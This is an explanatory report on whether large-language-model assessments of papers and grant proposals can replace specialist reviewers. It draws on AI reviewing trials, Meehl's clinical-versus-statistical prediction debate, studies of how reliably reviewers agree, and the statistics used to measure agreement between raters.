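# Can AI assessments replace expert judgement in science?

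## What would it mean for an AI assessment to replace a specialist's?

Scientists rely on one another to judge research. A journal editor asks two or three researchers who know a manuscript's subject whether the work is sound and worth publishing. A team reviewing a whole literature uses trained readers to extract the figures from each study. Large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write new text in response to instructions, now do versions of all this work. In this report, an AI assessment is a summary, coding, score or critique that such a model produces, and a specialist is a researcher who works in the subfield of the material, as distinct from a scientist in general.

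Suppose an editor trained in statistics must decide whether to publish a paper in functional analysis, the branch of mathematics that deals with infinite-dimensional spaces. An AI summary sets out the main theorem and the steps of its proof and mentions no fault. A specialist who reviewed the paper reports that one step is false and that the theorem therefore fails. Did the editor need the specialist?

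In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) ran two AI reviewers on papers with known errors: a single call to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their own system, PAT, which goes through a paper in several passes. In a paper on dual Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of linear maps. PAT built a counterexample to the claim, which invalidated the main theorem. An editor with PAT's report would already have had the decisive point. But an editor outside the field who has only one confident AI report cannot tell from reading it whether it is correct, so it is less clear that the report could replace a specialist's.

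### Kinds of output

The AI summary in the editor's case may have been a good one, since it accurately reported the authors' claims. A summary fails when it omits or distorts part of the paper, so it can be accurate even when the paper is wrong.

Other types of output fail in different ways. Data extraction, or coding, puts facts stated in a paper, such as the sample size or type of trial, into a table, where a second reader can check each cell. A score places the paper on a scale. A verdict is a yes-or-no judgement on the whole work, usually accept or reject. A referee's report consists mostly of review items, each a criticism of one aspect of the paper. Saying that an AI does any of these well requires a reference standard to compare it with: one expert, a panel, a later outcome or a proved answer.

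An AI's success at one part of an assessment is poor evidence that it can do the others. *ReviewerToo* (2025) tested AI reviewers on past submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The AI matched the accept-or-reject decision for 81.8% of papers, against 83.9% for the average human reviewer, and the human reviewers had an advantage because their own recommendations had fed into the decisions. But the AI reviewers were weak at judging novelty and theoretical contributions. Two assessors can also reject the same paper for different reasons, and an author needs those reasons to revise it. In Stanford's *Exploring AI’s growing role in scientific peer review*, the computer scientist James Zou similarly says that AI is strongest at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check, such as a number in a table that differs from the one in the text, and weaker at judging novelty and significance.

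### Degrees of replacement

How much people rely on the AI's output also matters. Jayaram and colleagues distinguish four roles, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars: a tool for authors, a tool for reviewers, a supporting reviewer, and total automation. For the question of replacement, it helps to divide the roles slightly differently, by what a person still does after the AI has finished.

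Some uses of AI assessment don't replace a specialist. ICLR offered authors free feedback from Google's PAT before the deadline for its 2027 conference. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) promised in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that reviewers would never see this feedback.

*When AI reviews science* (2026) describes using AI as a first screen, which filters out papers with obvious faults before specialists read the rest. Even in this seemingly modest role, the AI is the only assessor of the papers it rejects. Nobody looks at those papers again, so any mistaken rejections go unnoticed.

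An AI review can be added to the human reviews without replacing any of them. AAAI, a general AI conference, did this for 2026, and in July 2026 the journal TMLR began giving every submission one AI review, which covers only soundness, alongside the usual human ones. An AI review can also take the place of one person's on a panel. Jayaram and colleagues imagine AI systems writing two of a paper's four reviews, with a human chair deciding. They also sketch the fullest replacement, in which the AI is the sole assessor: an online repository that would host only papers an AI agent had vetted.

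Evidence for one of these degrees does not carry over to the next, and the PAT trials show why. Google gave authors access to the tool before the deadlines of two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Of the 857 authors who answered a survey, over 90% at each conference found the feedback very or mostly helpful. But only 55.8% at STOC and 64.8% at ICML called it mostly or entirely factual. The two findings sit together comfortably, because authors know their own papers and can throw out a false criticism in a minute. The editor in the opening case can't. Feedback of exactly this quality could therefore be a success as a tool for authors and a hazard as a sole assessor. (Authors who liked the tool may also have been readier to answer the survey.)

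*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants in the AAAI trial preferred the AI reviews to human ones on technical accuracy and suggestions for research, but found that the AI had difficulty telling which issues mattered most. Human reviewers reading the same paper can make that judgement, but an AI that takes a reviewer's place and recommends a verdict has to make it itself. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues more generally that giving useful feedback, finding a fatal flaw and reaching a reliable decision on publication are separate abilities.

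King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, write that earlier scholars had argued at most that AI should supplement human reviews. In October 2026 they reported that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, sees this as a limited demonstration that AI can do the reviewers' job of improving papers, but argues that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom that editor trusts.

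Journals may have to decide whether to use AI assessments before the debate is settled. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that journals using ScholarOne, a widely used submission system, received 3.86 million manuscripts in 2025, and that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. Reviewers have also become harder to find. They accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), and more than half say they use AI when reviewing, mostly at journals that give no guidance on it. In one case, the alternative to an AI assessment was no assessment. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026), published in December, includes a letter from a journal that rejected a paper unread because it lacked the capacity to review it.

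### How a language model produces an assessment

In the simplest arrangement, the model receives the paper's text and a set of instructions, then writes its reply a fragment of a word at a time, with each fragment depending on everything before it. Before answering, many current models write out long reasoning, which the user may never see.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes an AI reviewer, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, that depends a good deal on its instructions. The prompt describes the model as an AI researcher reviewing for a prestigious conference and includes the official reviewer guidelines from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as a rubric. The model must fill in a fixed form with a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and an overall mark from 1 to 10. The system produces five independent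 reviews and then merges them into one.

Checking a hard proof in a technical paper takes a lot of working, and a model can run out of room in a single call before it reaches the end. Repeated calls are of limited help because a person has to sort through the results. Jayaram and colleagues give an example in which each pass lists ten possible problems and has a one-in-ten chance of including a critical error. Ten passes would leave a person with about a hundred complaints to check in the hope of finding one that matters.

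Agent systems, in which software calls models repeatedly and lets them use tools, are designed to overcome this. They can search the literature or open the code that came with a paper. In PAT, one agent divides the paper into segments by theme and assigns more computation to the difficult ones. Other agents check one segment each, with the full paper for context. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented references. On 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 known errors, PAT found 26 of the errors (89.7%) and the single call found 16 (55.2%). The sample is small, and the figures don't include false alarms. Authors in the pilots complained that PAT sometimes said a correct proof was wrong.

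The phrase "an AI assessment" thus covers quite different procedures, even when the same model sits underneath them.

### The clinical-statistical debate

Psychologists had a version of this argument long before language models. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning a file of facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, a trained person studies the file and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, which later writers call mechanical, a clerk applies a fixed rule to the facts. Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies comparing the two, depending on how strictly one chose them (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and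 Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, later rejected that exception, arguing that its statistics were inflated.

The rules were often crude. In a study by Theodore Sarbin, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 first-year students from two numbers, high school rank and an aptitude score. University counsellors made their predictions from the same numbers plus personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Both sets of predictions correlated at about 0.70 with women's actual grades. For men, the correlation was 0.45 for the clerk and 0.35 for the counsellors. Meehl treated the study as showing no significant difference, but four decades later he and Grove called the gap for men significant.

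Another study in the book is relevant to using AI as an extra opinion. Counsellors who saw the equation's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the equation alone, though this result was only borderline significant. Poor predictors who saw the equation's prediction improved to the level of good ones.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians. Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies that favoured mechanical prediction, 64 that showed rough equality and 8 that favoured clinicians, treating a gap such as 60% correct against 50% as a win. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common. In most of the 136 studies, clinicians had more information than the mechanical method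 used, and their training and experience made little difference to the outcome.

Why should this happen so reliably? Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, thinks the terms of the contest nearly settle it. Meehl considered only questions with a few possible answers and data that a rule could take in, and scored both sides on their average over many cases:

average score = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

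Here N is the number of people, pᵢ is the prediction for person i, yᵢ is what happened, and S is the score for that prediction. People with identical files can't be told apart from the files alone, so the best prediction for them depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. For example, if 70 of 100 parolees with identical files stay out of trouble, a rule that predicts success for all of them gets 70 right. A psychiatrist who knows only what is in the file and picks out 30 as likely failures can expect to be right about 49 of the other 70 and 9 of the 30, or 58 in total.

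The psychiatrist can beat the rule only by knowing something that isn't in the file. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Meehl granted that clinicians might notice such exceptions, but insisted on counting how often this improved their predictions. The equivalent in science would be specialists' unwritten knowledge of a method or a laboratory.

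In judging research, this result applies to scores and verdicts, which have few possible values. It does not apply to the list of criticisms, since Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. His studies also had an outcome independent of both the clinicians and the statistical formulas, such as whether a parolee reoffended. Assessments of papers often lack such an outcome. The usual reference standard for a new paper is what specialists said about it, and an AI judged against that standard can at best match the specialists, even where they are wrong (and they often disagree among themselves).

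### How a language model differs from a formula

Meehl did not, then, settle the matter in favour of machines, and his formulas also differed from language models. They produced numbers that anyone could later compare with the facts, whereas a language model produces prose that somebody has to judge. Fluent prose can also persuade a reader who has no means of checking it.

An AI assessment's method is also not fixed in advance. Grove and Meehl required a mechanical procedure's predictions to be exactly reproducible. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which several models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same scores all ten times for only 56.5% of the papers. Human reviewers would surely fail such a strict test, and combining several reviews removes some of the variation, but Sarbin's clerk would have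 passed it every time. A finding about AI assessment therefore applies to a particular model with particular instructions, and changing the instructions creates a new procedure that has to be tested.

The most important difference between Sarbin's equation and a language model is what they were built from. The equation was fitted to outcomes, the grades of earlier students, whereas a language model learns largely from text, and much of what it learns about science comes from papers, textbooks and reviews that experts wrote. This lets it attempt the open-ended questions that Meehl left to clinicians, which no equation of the period could handle. But it may also learn the experts' faults. One known worry that King and Worthington list is a learned bias towards authors who are famous, senior or at well-known institutions. If such a model agrees with a specialist, that is weaker evidence that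 both are right than if an equation fitted to outcomes had agreed, because the model may have learned the specialist's mistake from the specialist's own field.

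## How far do specialists agree with one another?

The result of comparing an AI's assessment with a specialist's may depend on which specialist is chosen. The choice matters less if specialists who read the same work usually come to the same judgement.

### The NeurIPS experiments

The two researchers who ran paper selection for the NeurIPS conference in 2014 tested how often reviewers agree. They drew about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random, split the reviewers into two groups, and had each group evaluate those papers separately through the whole process. Before the results came in, one researcher guessed that the groups would disagree on 25% of the papers, and the other guessed 20%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the groups disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9%.

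The two committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Both turned down the same 101 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so a different committee would have changed about half of the conference's programme.

The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers, so two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

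Some conflicts involved a decision that a committee had itself marked as one that could go either way. If these don't count as conflicts, the rate drops to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite verdicts. The committees agreed least about the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks and other special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

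The 23.0% also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of submissions. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used that figure to check a statistical model that estimates, from public scores, how often two committees at ICLR would have disagreed. The model put the rate at 20 to 25% in each year from 2017 to 2025, with no robust trend, though it somewhat underestimated disagreement when tested against the 2021 experiment.

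Huang's data are final scores, which reviewers settle after reading one another's reviews. Their first impressions show a different pattern. In *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) estimate that the correlation between two reviewers' initial opinions of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. The estimated variance between papers fell by a third, while through 2025 the ratings of any one paper were no more scattered than before. This suggests that the correlation fell because the papers were closer together, not because reviewing became careless. By 2025, six in ten ratings were one of the two marginal grades on either side of the acceptance line.

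### Referees and grant panels

Journal referees often disagree about the same manuscript. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, which means that about a third of the variation in referees' ratings came from real differences between manuscripts and the rest from disagreement among referees. Among studies that reported Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, the mean was 0.17.

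Even the mean of 0.34 may overstate how much specialists agree. Larger studies reported lower agreement, which suggests that small studies that found low agreement tended to go unpublished. A pooling method that gives large studies more weight lowers the mean to 0.23. Bornmann and colleagues found no difference between disciplines, although many people expect natural scientists to agree more than social scientists.

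The most pessimistic result comes from a study of grant review, in which Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assess 25 real proposals in a close imitation of the agency's procedure. The estimated reliability of a single reviewer's score was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. According to the university's account, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), each reviewer was consistent in how they turned the weaknesses they saw into a score, but different reviewers did it differently.

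Some later writers took this to mean that grant review is arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that all 25 proposals had won funding, either at once or after revision. An ICC compares the differences between proposals with the disagreement about each one, so it must be low when the proposals are nearly equal in quality. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, they found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.34. When they excluded about the lowest-scoring third and recalculated, the estimate fell to zero, even though the remaining applications had the same reviewers and scores as before.

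Reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones, but they offer little help in choosing among strong ones, which is what funders mostly need to do. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35% of the top ones. Part of that gap is arithmetic, since few scores meet a high threshold. Pairs with closer expertise in the subject agreed no more often than other pairs.

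In the largest recent study, specialists agreed with one another slightly less than other reviewers did. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Disagreement was larger among reviewers whom a funder had picked for their knowledge of the topic than among general panel members, by about 15% of the average, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders.

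One exception is *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research*, which reports very high agreement among reviewers of a European fellowship scheme and suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain it. If nearly every proposal gets a high mark, reviewers' marks will be close even if they disagree about which proposals are best.

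### Noise and differences of perspective

Hesselberg and colleagues use a classification from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who distinguish three sources of disagreement. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise), some are harsher on particular kinds of case (pattern noise), and the same judge may score the same case differently on another day (occasion noise).

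Only the last of these is plainly a defect in the expert's judgement. If a referee would have given the same paper a different score next week, with no new information and no change of mind about what matters, an editor can learn nothing about the paper from the difference. Pattern noise, as the classification calls it, may be worth having. A statistician may mark a study down for its weak analysis while a clinician values its research question, and both may be right. Bornmann and colleagues quote Langfeldt's argument that low agreement can be a sign of a highly competent panel, because its members represent a wide range of views about what makes research valuable. A referee's general harshness matters less than either, because organisers can estimate and subtract it.

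Cortes and Lawrence split each review score from the 2014 conference into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for harshness, about half of the variation in scores came from personal opinion. These figures can't be used to separate considered judgement from the mood of the day within that half.

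Having reviewers score the same proposal twice shows how much of their disagreement is stable and how much is noise. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found no earlier study that had done this with grant reviewers. They had 83 experienced reviewers score summaries of proposals, then score them again two weeks later. For the strongest proposal, which everyone read, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two overall scores was 0.61. Since all 83 were scoring the same text, this means that about three-fifths of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between reviewers, and two-fifths from reviewers' inconsistency with themselves. For three weaker proposals, the ICCs were 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62, but each is based on 30 reviewers or fewer, so the zero deserves little weight. Some reviewers probably remembered their first scores,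 which would make them look more consistent than they were.

Referees can disagree because their scores are noisy or because they have different perspectives. Either way, an author suffers when a paper goes to an unsympathetic referee. Averaging several scores reduces noise, but differences in perspective call for an editor who chooses referees deliberately and reads their reasons.

Discussion can conceal disagreement among reviewers by bringing the members of a panel closer together without bringing separate panels closer. A presentation on the Wisconsin research at NIH (2017) gives chance-corrected agreement of 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion and 0.67 within panels afterwards. Between panels, agreement after discussion was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. At NeurIPS in 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it.

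Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how such movement affects selection. They changed first-round ICLR scores the way real reviewers do, but added no new information about the papers. For 2025, agreement rose while the share of selected papers that belonged among the best 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation leaves out the fact that real discussions can also correct mistakes. Still, a single panel's scores after discussion will make experts look more reliable than they are, and someone testing an AI often has no other scores to use.

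### The agreement ceiling

If two specialists agree only loosely, no assessor can agree closely with both. The limit can be worked out from their reliability.

Let X be a referee's score for a paper. It is the sum of T, the average score that a very large number of comparable referees would give, and an error E, which includes both noise and personal perspective. Similarly, let the AI's score Y be the sum of U, its average over many runs, and an error F that varies from run to run. The reliability of each score is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part:

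r_X = Var(T) / Var(X)  and  r_Y = Var(U) / Var(Y)

Assume that the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U. Then X and Y vary together only because T and U do, so their covariance equals the correlation of T and U times the standard deviations of T and U. To get the correlation of X and Y, divide by the standard deviations of X and Y. The ratio of T's standard deviation to X's is √r_X, and the ratio of U's to Y's is √r_Y, which gives

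observed correlation = true correlation × √(r_X × r_Y)

A perfect assessor would have a true correlation of 1 and no error of its own, so its expected correlation with an expert whose reliability is r_X would be √r_X, the agreement ceiling. If a single referee has a reliability of 0.34, as in the journal studies, even a perfect assessor can be expected to correlate with that referee at no more than √0.34, or about 0.58.

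Averaging referees raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. The reliability of an average of n referees, each with reliability r, follows the Spearman-Brown formula:

r_n = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For three referees, the formula gives a reliability of 3 × 0.34 / (1 + 2 × 0.34), or about 0.61. Erosheva and colleagues found the same value for three NIH reviewers. The ceiling rises to about 0.78. The table applies both formulas to the journal figure and to the lowest of the four Norwegian funders' reliability figures.

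| Referees averaged | Reliability, starting from 0.34 | Ceiling | Reliability, starting from 0.18 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

Reviewers agree less when the work they are judging is of similar quality. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) analysed the scores that 412 scientists gave to 48 proposals, all of which eventually won funding. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of only 0.2, which limits its correlation with any measure of proposal quality to about 0.45. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would take twelve reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that raising the number of reviews per paper at ICLR 2027 from about 3.1 to 3.9 would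 take about fifty more working years of researchers' time. In their model, this would raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

The "true" score T in this derivation is only the referees' consensus. If every referee favours famous authors, T includes that bias, and a perfect assessor would reproduce it. The ceiling also assumes that the AI doesn't share one referee's peculiarities. An AI with the same stable preferences as one specialist could agree with that specialist more closely than 0.58, but would then agree less with the others.

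### What the ceiling implies for comparisons with AI

A low correlation between an AI's scores and an expert's may be due mostly to the unreliability of the expert's scores. Suppose an AI's scores correlate at 0.40 with those of single referees whose reliability is 0.34, and at 0.80 with its own scores on a second run. The true correlation is then 0.40 / √(0.34 × 0.80), or about 0.77, which is respectable. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) similarly argues that weak or moderate correlations with reviewers' scores do not by themselves show that a model is inadequate.

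Unreliable expert judgements cannot fully explain a very low correlation between AI and expert scores. An AI that gave identical scores on every run and correlated at 0.10 with those referees would have a true correlation of just 0.17. The reliability figure used in this correction also has to come from similar material, because a figure from a full range of manuscripts will overstate the highest correlation an AI could reach on papers that have already passed a selection. The safest course is to have a second expert judge some of the same items, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did for 908 review items.

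The same arithmetic makes "as good as human agreement" a weaker claim than it sounds. When individual referees' scores have a reliability of 0.34, two referees correlate at 0.34. A perfectly repeatable AI could correlate with a referee just as well if its true correlation with the consensus were 0.58, and its scores would then account for only about a third of the variation in the consensus. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), independent reviewers put two papers from the same conference in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper uses this rate as its human benchmark.

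The level of agreement an AI must reach to match experts can be even lower for accept-or-reject verdicts. At NeurIPS in 2021, two committees reviewing the same papers reached the same verdict on 77.0% of them. An assessor that rejected every paper would have matched a committee's verdict on about 77.3%.

An AI can also be more consistent than humans without judging any better. *APRES* (2026) found that AI review committees could be considerably more consistent with one another than the human committees at NeurIPS, although some models from different families agreed less than a random baseline. Cortes and Lawrence had already pointed out that two committees would agree if both chose papers by the number of references.

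## How is agreement between an AI and a specialist measured?

The same two sets of judgements can show excellent agreement by one formula and almost none by another. The formulas differ most when one answer is much more common than the other, which is usual in judging research. For example, selective conferences reject most submissions, and specialists who check a referee's criticisms find most of them correct.

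### Yes-or-no judgements

Suppose a specialist and an AI each decide whether 100 criticisms of a paper are correct. Both say yes to 86 and both say no to 2. Of the other 12, the specialist alone accepts 6 and the AI alone accepts 6. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which they give the same answer:

a = (86 + 2) / 100 = 0.88

High agreement was almost unavoidable because each rater accepted 92 of the 100 criticisms. Even if they had never rejected the same one, they would still have agreed on 84.

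Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that two unrelated raters would reach if each kept to their usual rate of yes answers. If those rates are π₁ and π₂, then

e = π₁π₂ + (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)  and  kappa = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here the expected agreement e is 0.92 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.853, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.18. If yes and no had been equally common, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) warn in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappas from different studies can be compared only in broad terms, because kappa depends on how common each answer is.

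Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different allowance for chance:

γ = 2π(1 − π)  and  AC1 = (a − γ) / (1 − γ)

where π is the average of the two rates of yes answers. In the example γ is about 0.147 and AC1 is 0.86. The statistician Kilem Gwet assumed that raters guess on only some of the items, by tossing a fair coin, and took an even balance of answers as a sign of guessing. When nearly every answer is yes, the formula therefore puts very little of the agreement down to chance. With more than two categories, γ becomes the sum of π(1 − π) over the categories, divided by one less than their number. It can never exceed 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, even if some of the raters answer at random.

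*Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) objects to this because 2π(1 − π) is the probability that two unrelated raters would *disagree*. For a fixed percent agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the answers become more lopsided, while kappa falls. In the paper's example, two raters each say yes to 90% of the items and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement those rates allow. Their kappa is −0.11 and their AC1 is 0.76.

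The table compares the AI in the example with some others. It includes Krippendorff's alpha, a further chance-corrected measure explained below.

| Assessor compared with the specialist | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI in the example | 88% | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Says yes to 92% of items at random | 85% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Says yes to everything | 92% | 0 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
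| Agrees on 88%, with yes and no equally common | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

An assessor that accepts every criticism scores higher than the AI on percent agreement and on AC1, although it rejects none of the eight criticisms that the specialist rejected. AC1 is stable when one answer is much more common, but mostly because it then stays close to percent agreement. Kappa is safer than AC1 for testing whether an AI can tell good criticisms from bad ones, and it helps to report agreement on the rare answer separately. In the example, the AI rejected only two of the eight criticisms the specialist rejected.

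Real specialists produce very similar figures. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, pairs of specialists independently judged the same review items from 27 papers. They rated an item's significance only if they found it correct, and its evidence only if they also found it at least marginally significant.

| Judgement | Items | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
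| How significant is it? (three levels) | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The specialists agreed most about significance when agreement is measured by kappa, but least when it is measured by AC1. The paper uses AC1 as its main measure because the answers were so lopsided, and calls the agreement on correctness and evidence almost perfect. But the kappa for evidence was 0.12, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 86% agreement, against the 88% observed. If the two specialists in each pair said no about equally often, the second agreed with only about one in five of the first's judgements that the evidence was insufficient, and a little over a third of the first's judgements that a criticism was incorrect. One specialist's judgement that a criticism is incorrect is therefore a weak reference standard for an AI.

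The phrase "almost perfect" comes from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed for kappa, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and anything above 0.80 is almost perfect. They acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, which is usually larger than kappa, often by a lot.

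Kappa, in its basic form, also needs the same two raters for every item, which rarely suits peer review, where each paper has its own referees. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters and tolerates gaps:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between ratings of the same item. The expected disagreement is the average difference between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. For categories, the difference is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For scores, researchers usually square the difference. In the example, the observed disagreement is 0.12 and the expected disagreement is about 0.148, which gives an alpha of 0.19. Geijer and colleagues note that a low alpha could mean either that one rater is consistently harsher or that the ratings are scattered at random. An editor could allow for consistent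 harshness but not for random scatter.

### Scores on a scale

With scores, a researcher has to decide whether the AI should put papers in the same order as the specialist or give them the same marks. Spearman's rank correlation measures only the order. For n items without ties, where d is the difference between an item's two ranks,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

If a specialist gives three papers 3, 5 and 7 and an AI gives them 5, 7 and 9, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the AI's scores are all two points higher. The difference wouldn't matter to an editor choosing the best of the three, but an editor who accepts everything above 6 would take one paper using the specialist's scores and two using the AI's.

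The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes in two versions that treat the AI's generosity differently:

consistency = V_items / (V_items + V_error)

absolute agreement = V_items / (V_items + V_raters + V_error)

V_items is the variance due to real differences between papers, V_raters is the variance due to some raters being harsher overall, and V_error is the rest. For these three papers, V_items is 4, V_raters is 2 and V_error is 0. The consistency version is therefore 1, and the absolute-agreement version is 4/6, or 0.67.

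An ICC can also describe either one rater's score or the average of several, and the average always looks more reliable. Geijer and colleagues think an ICC cannot be interpreted unless these choices are reported. They also repeat the advice to use at least 30 varied items and three raters.

Bland-Altman limits describe disagreement in the units of the scale itself. A researcher subtracts the specialist's score from the AI's for every paper and calculates

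limits = mean difference ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

Suppose the AI's scores on a ten-point scale are on average half a point higher than the specialist's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5. The limits of agreement are then −2.4 and +3.4, so for about 95% of papers the AI's score will be between 2.4 points below the specialist's and 3.4 above. That range is too wide for a journal whose grades are two points apart. But the limits don't show how much the papers themselves differ, and a three-point gap means less on a scale from 1 to 100.

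A Bland-Altman plot shows whether disagreement changes along the scale by plotting the difference between each pair of scores against their average. An AI that gives 4, 5 and 6 where the specialist gives 3, 5 and 7 has a rank correlation of 1 and a mean difference of zero, but it scores the weakest paper higher than the specialist does and the best paper lower. Geijer and colleagues show a similar pattern in scores from two radiologic raters. The pattern is obvious in the Bland-Altman plot but not in an ordinary scatterplot, where the correlation is 0.94. They recommend using the plot only for description, since its statistical assumptions can fail.

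### Why closeness rewards blandness

Many studies report how far an AI's scores are from a specialist's on average. By this measure, an assessor with no judgement can beat a good referee. Suppose the reference scores for three papers are 3, 5 and 7, and a second human gives them 1, 7 and 9. The second human is off by 2 points on every paper but ranks all three correctly. An assessor that gives every paper a 5 is off by 2, 0 and 2, an average of 1.33, so it is closer to the reference scores even though it can't rank the papers.

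This isn't a quirk of three convenient numbers. Let s_A and s_H be the standard deviations of an assessor's scores and of the reference scores, and r the correlation between them. The average squared distance between the two sets of scores is

(difference in means)² + (s_A − s_H)² + 2 × s_A × s_H × (1 − r)

An assessor that gives every paper the average reference score has an average squared error of s_H², the variance of the reference scores. A second human whose scores have the same mean and spread as the first's has an average squared error of 2 × s_H² × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between the two humans' scores. This is larger than s_H² whenever r is below 0.5. Journal referees in the pooled studies correlated at about 0.34, which makes the second referee's error 1.32 times that of the assessor that always gives the mean. A claim that an AI predicts a referee's score more closely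 than another referee does may therefore show very little.

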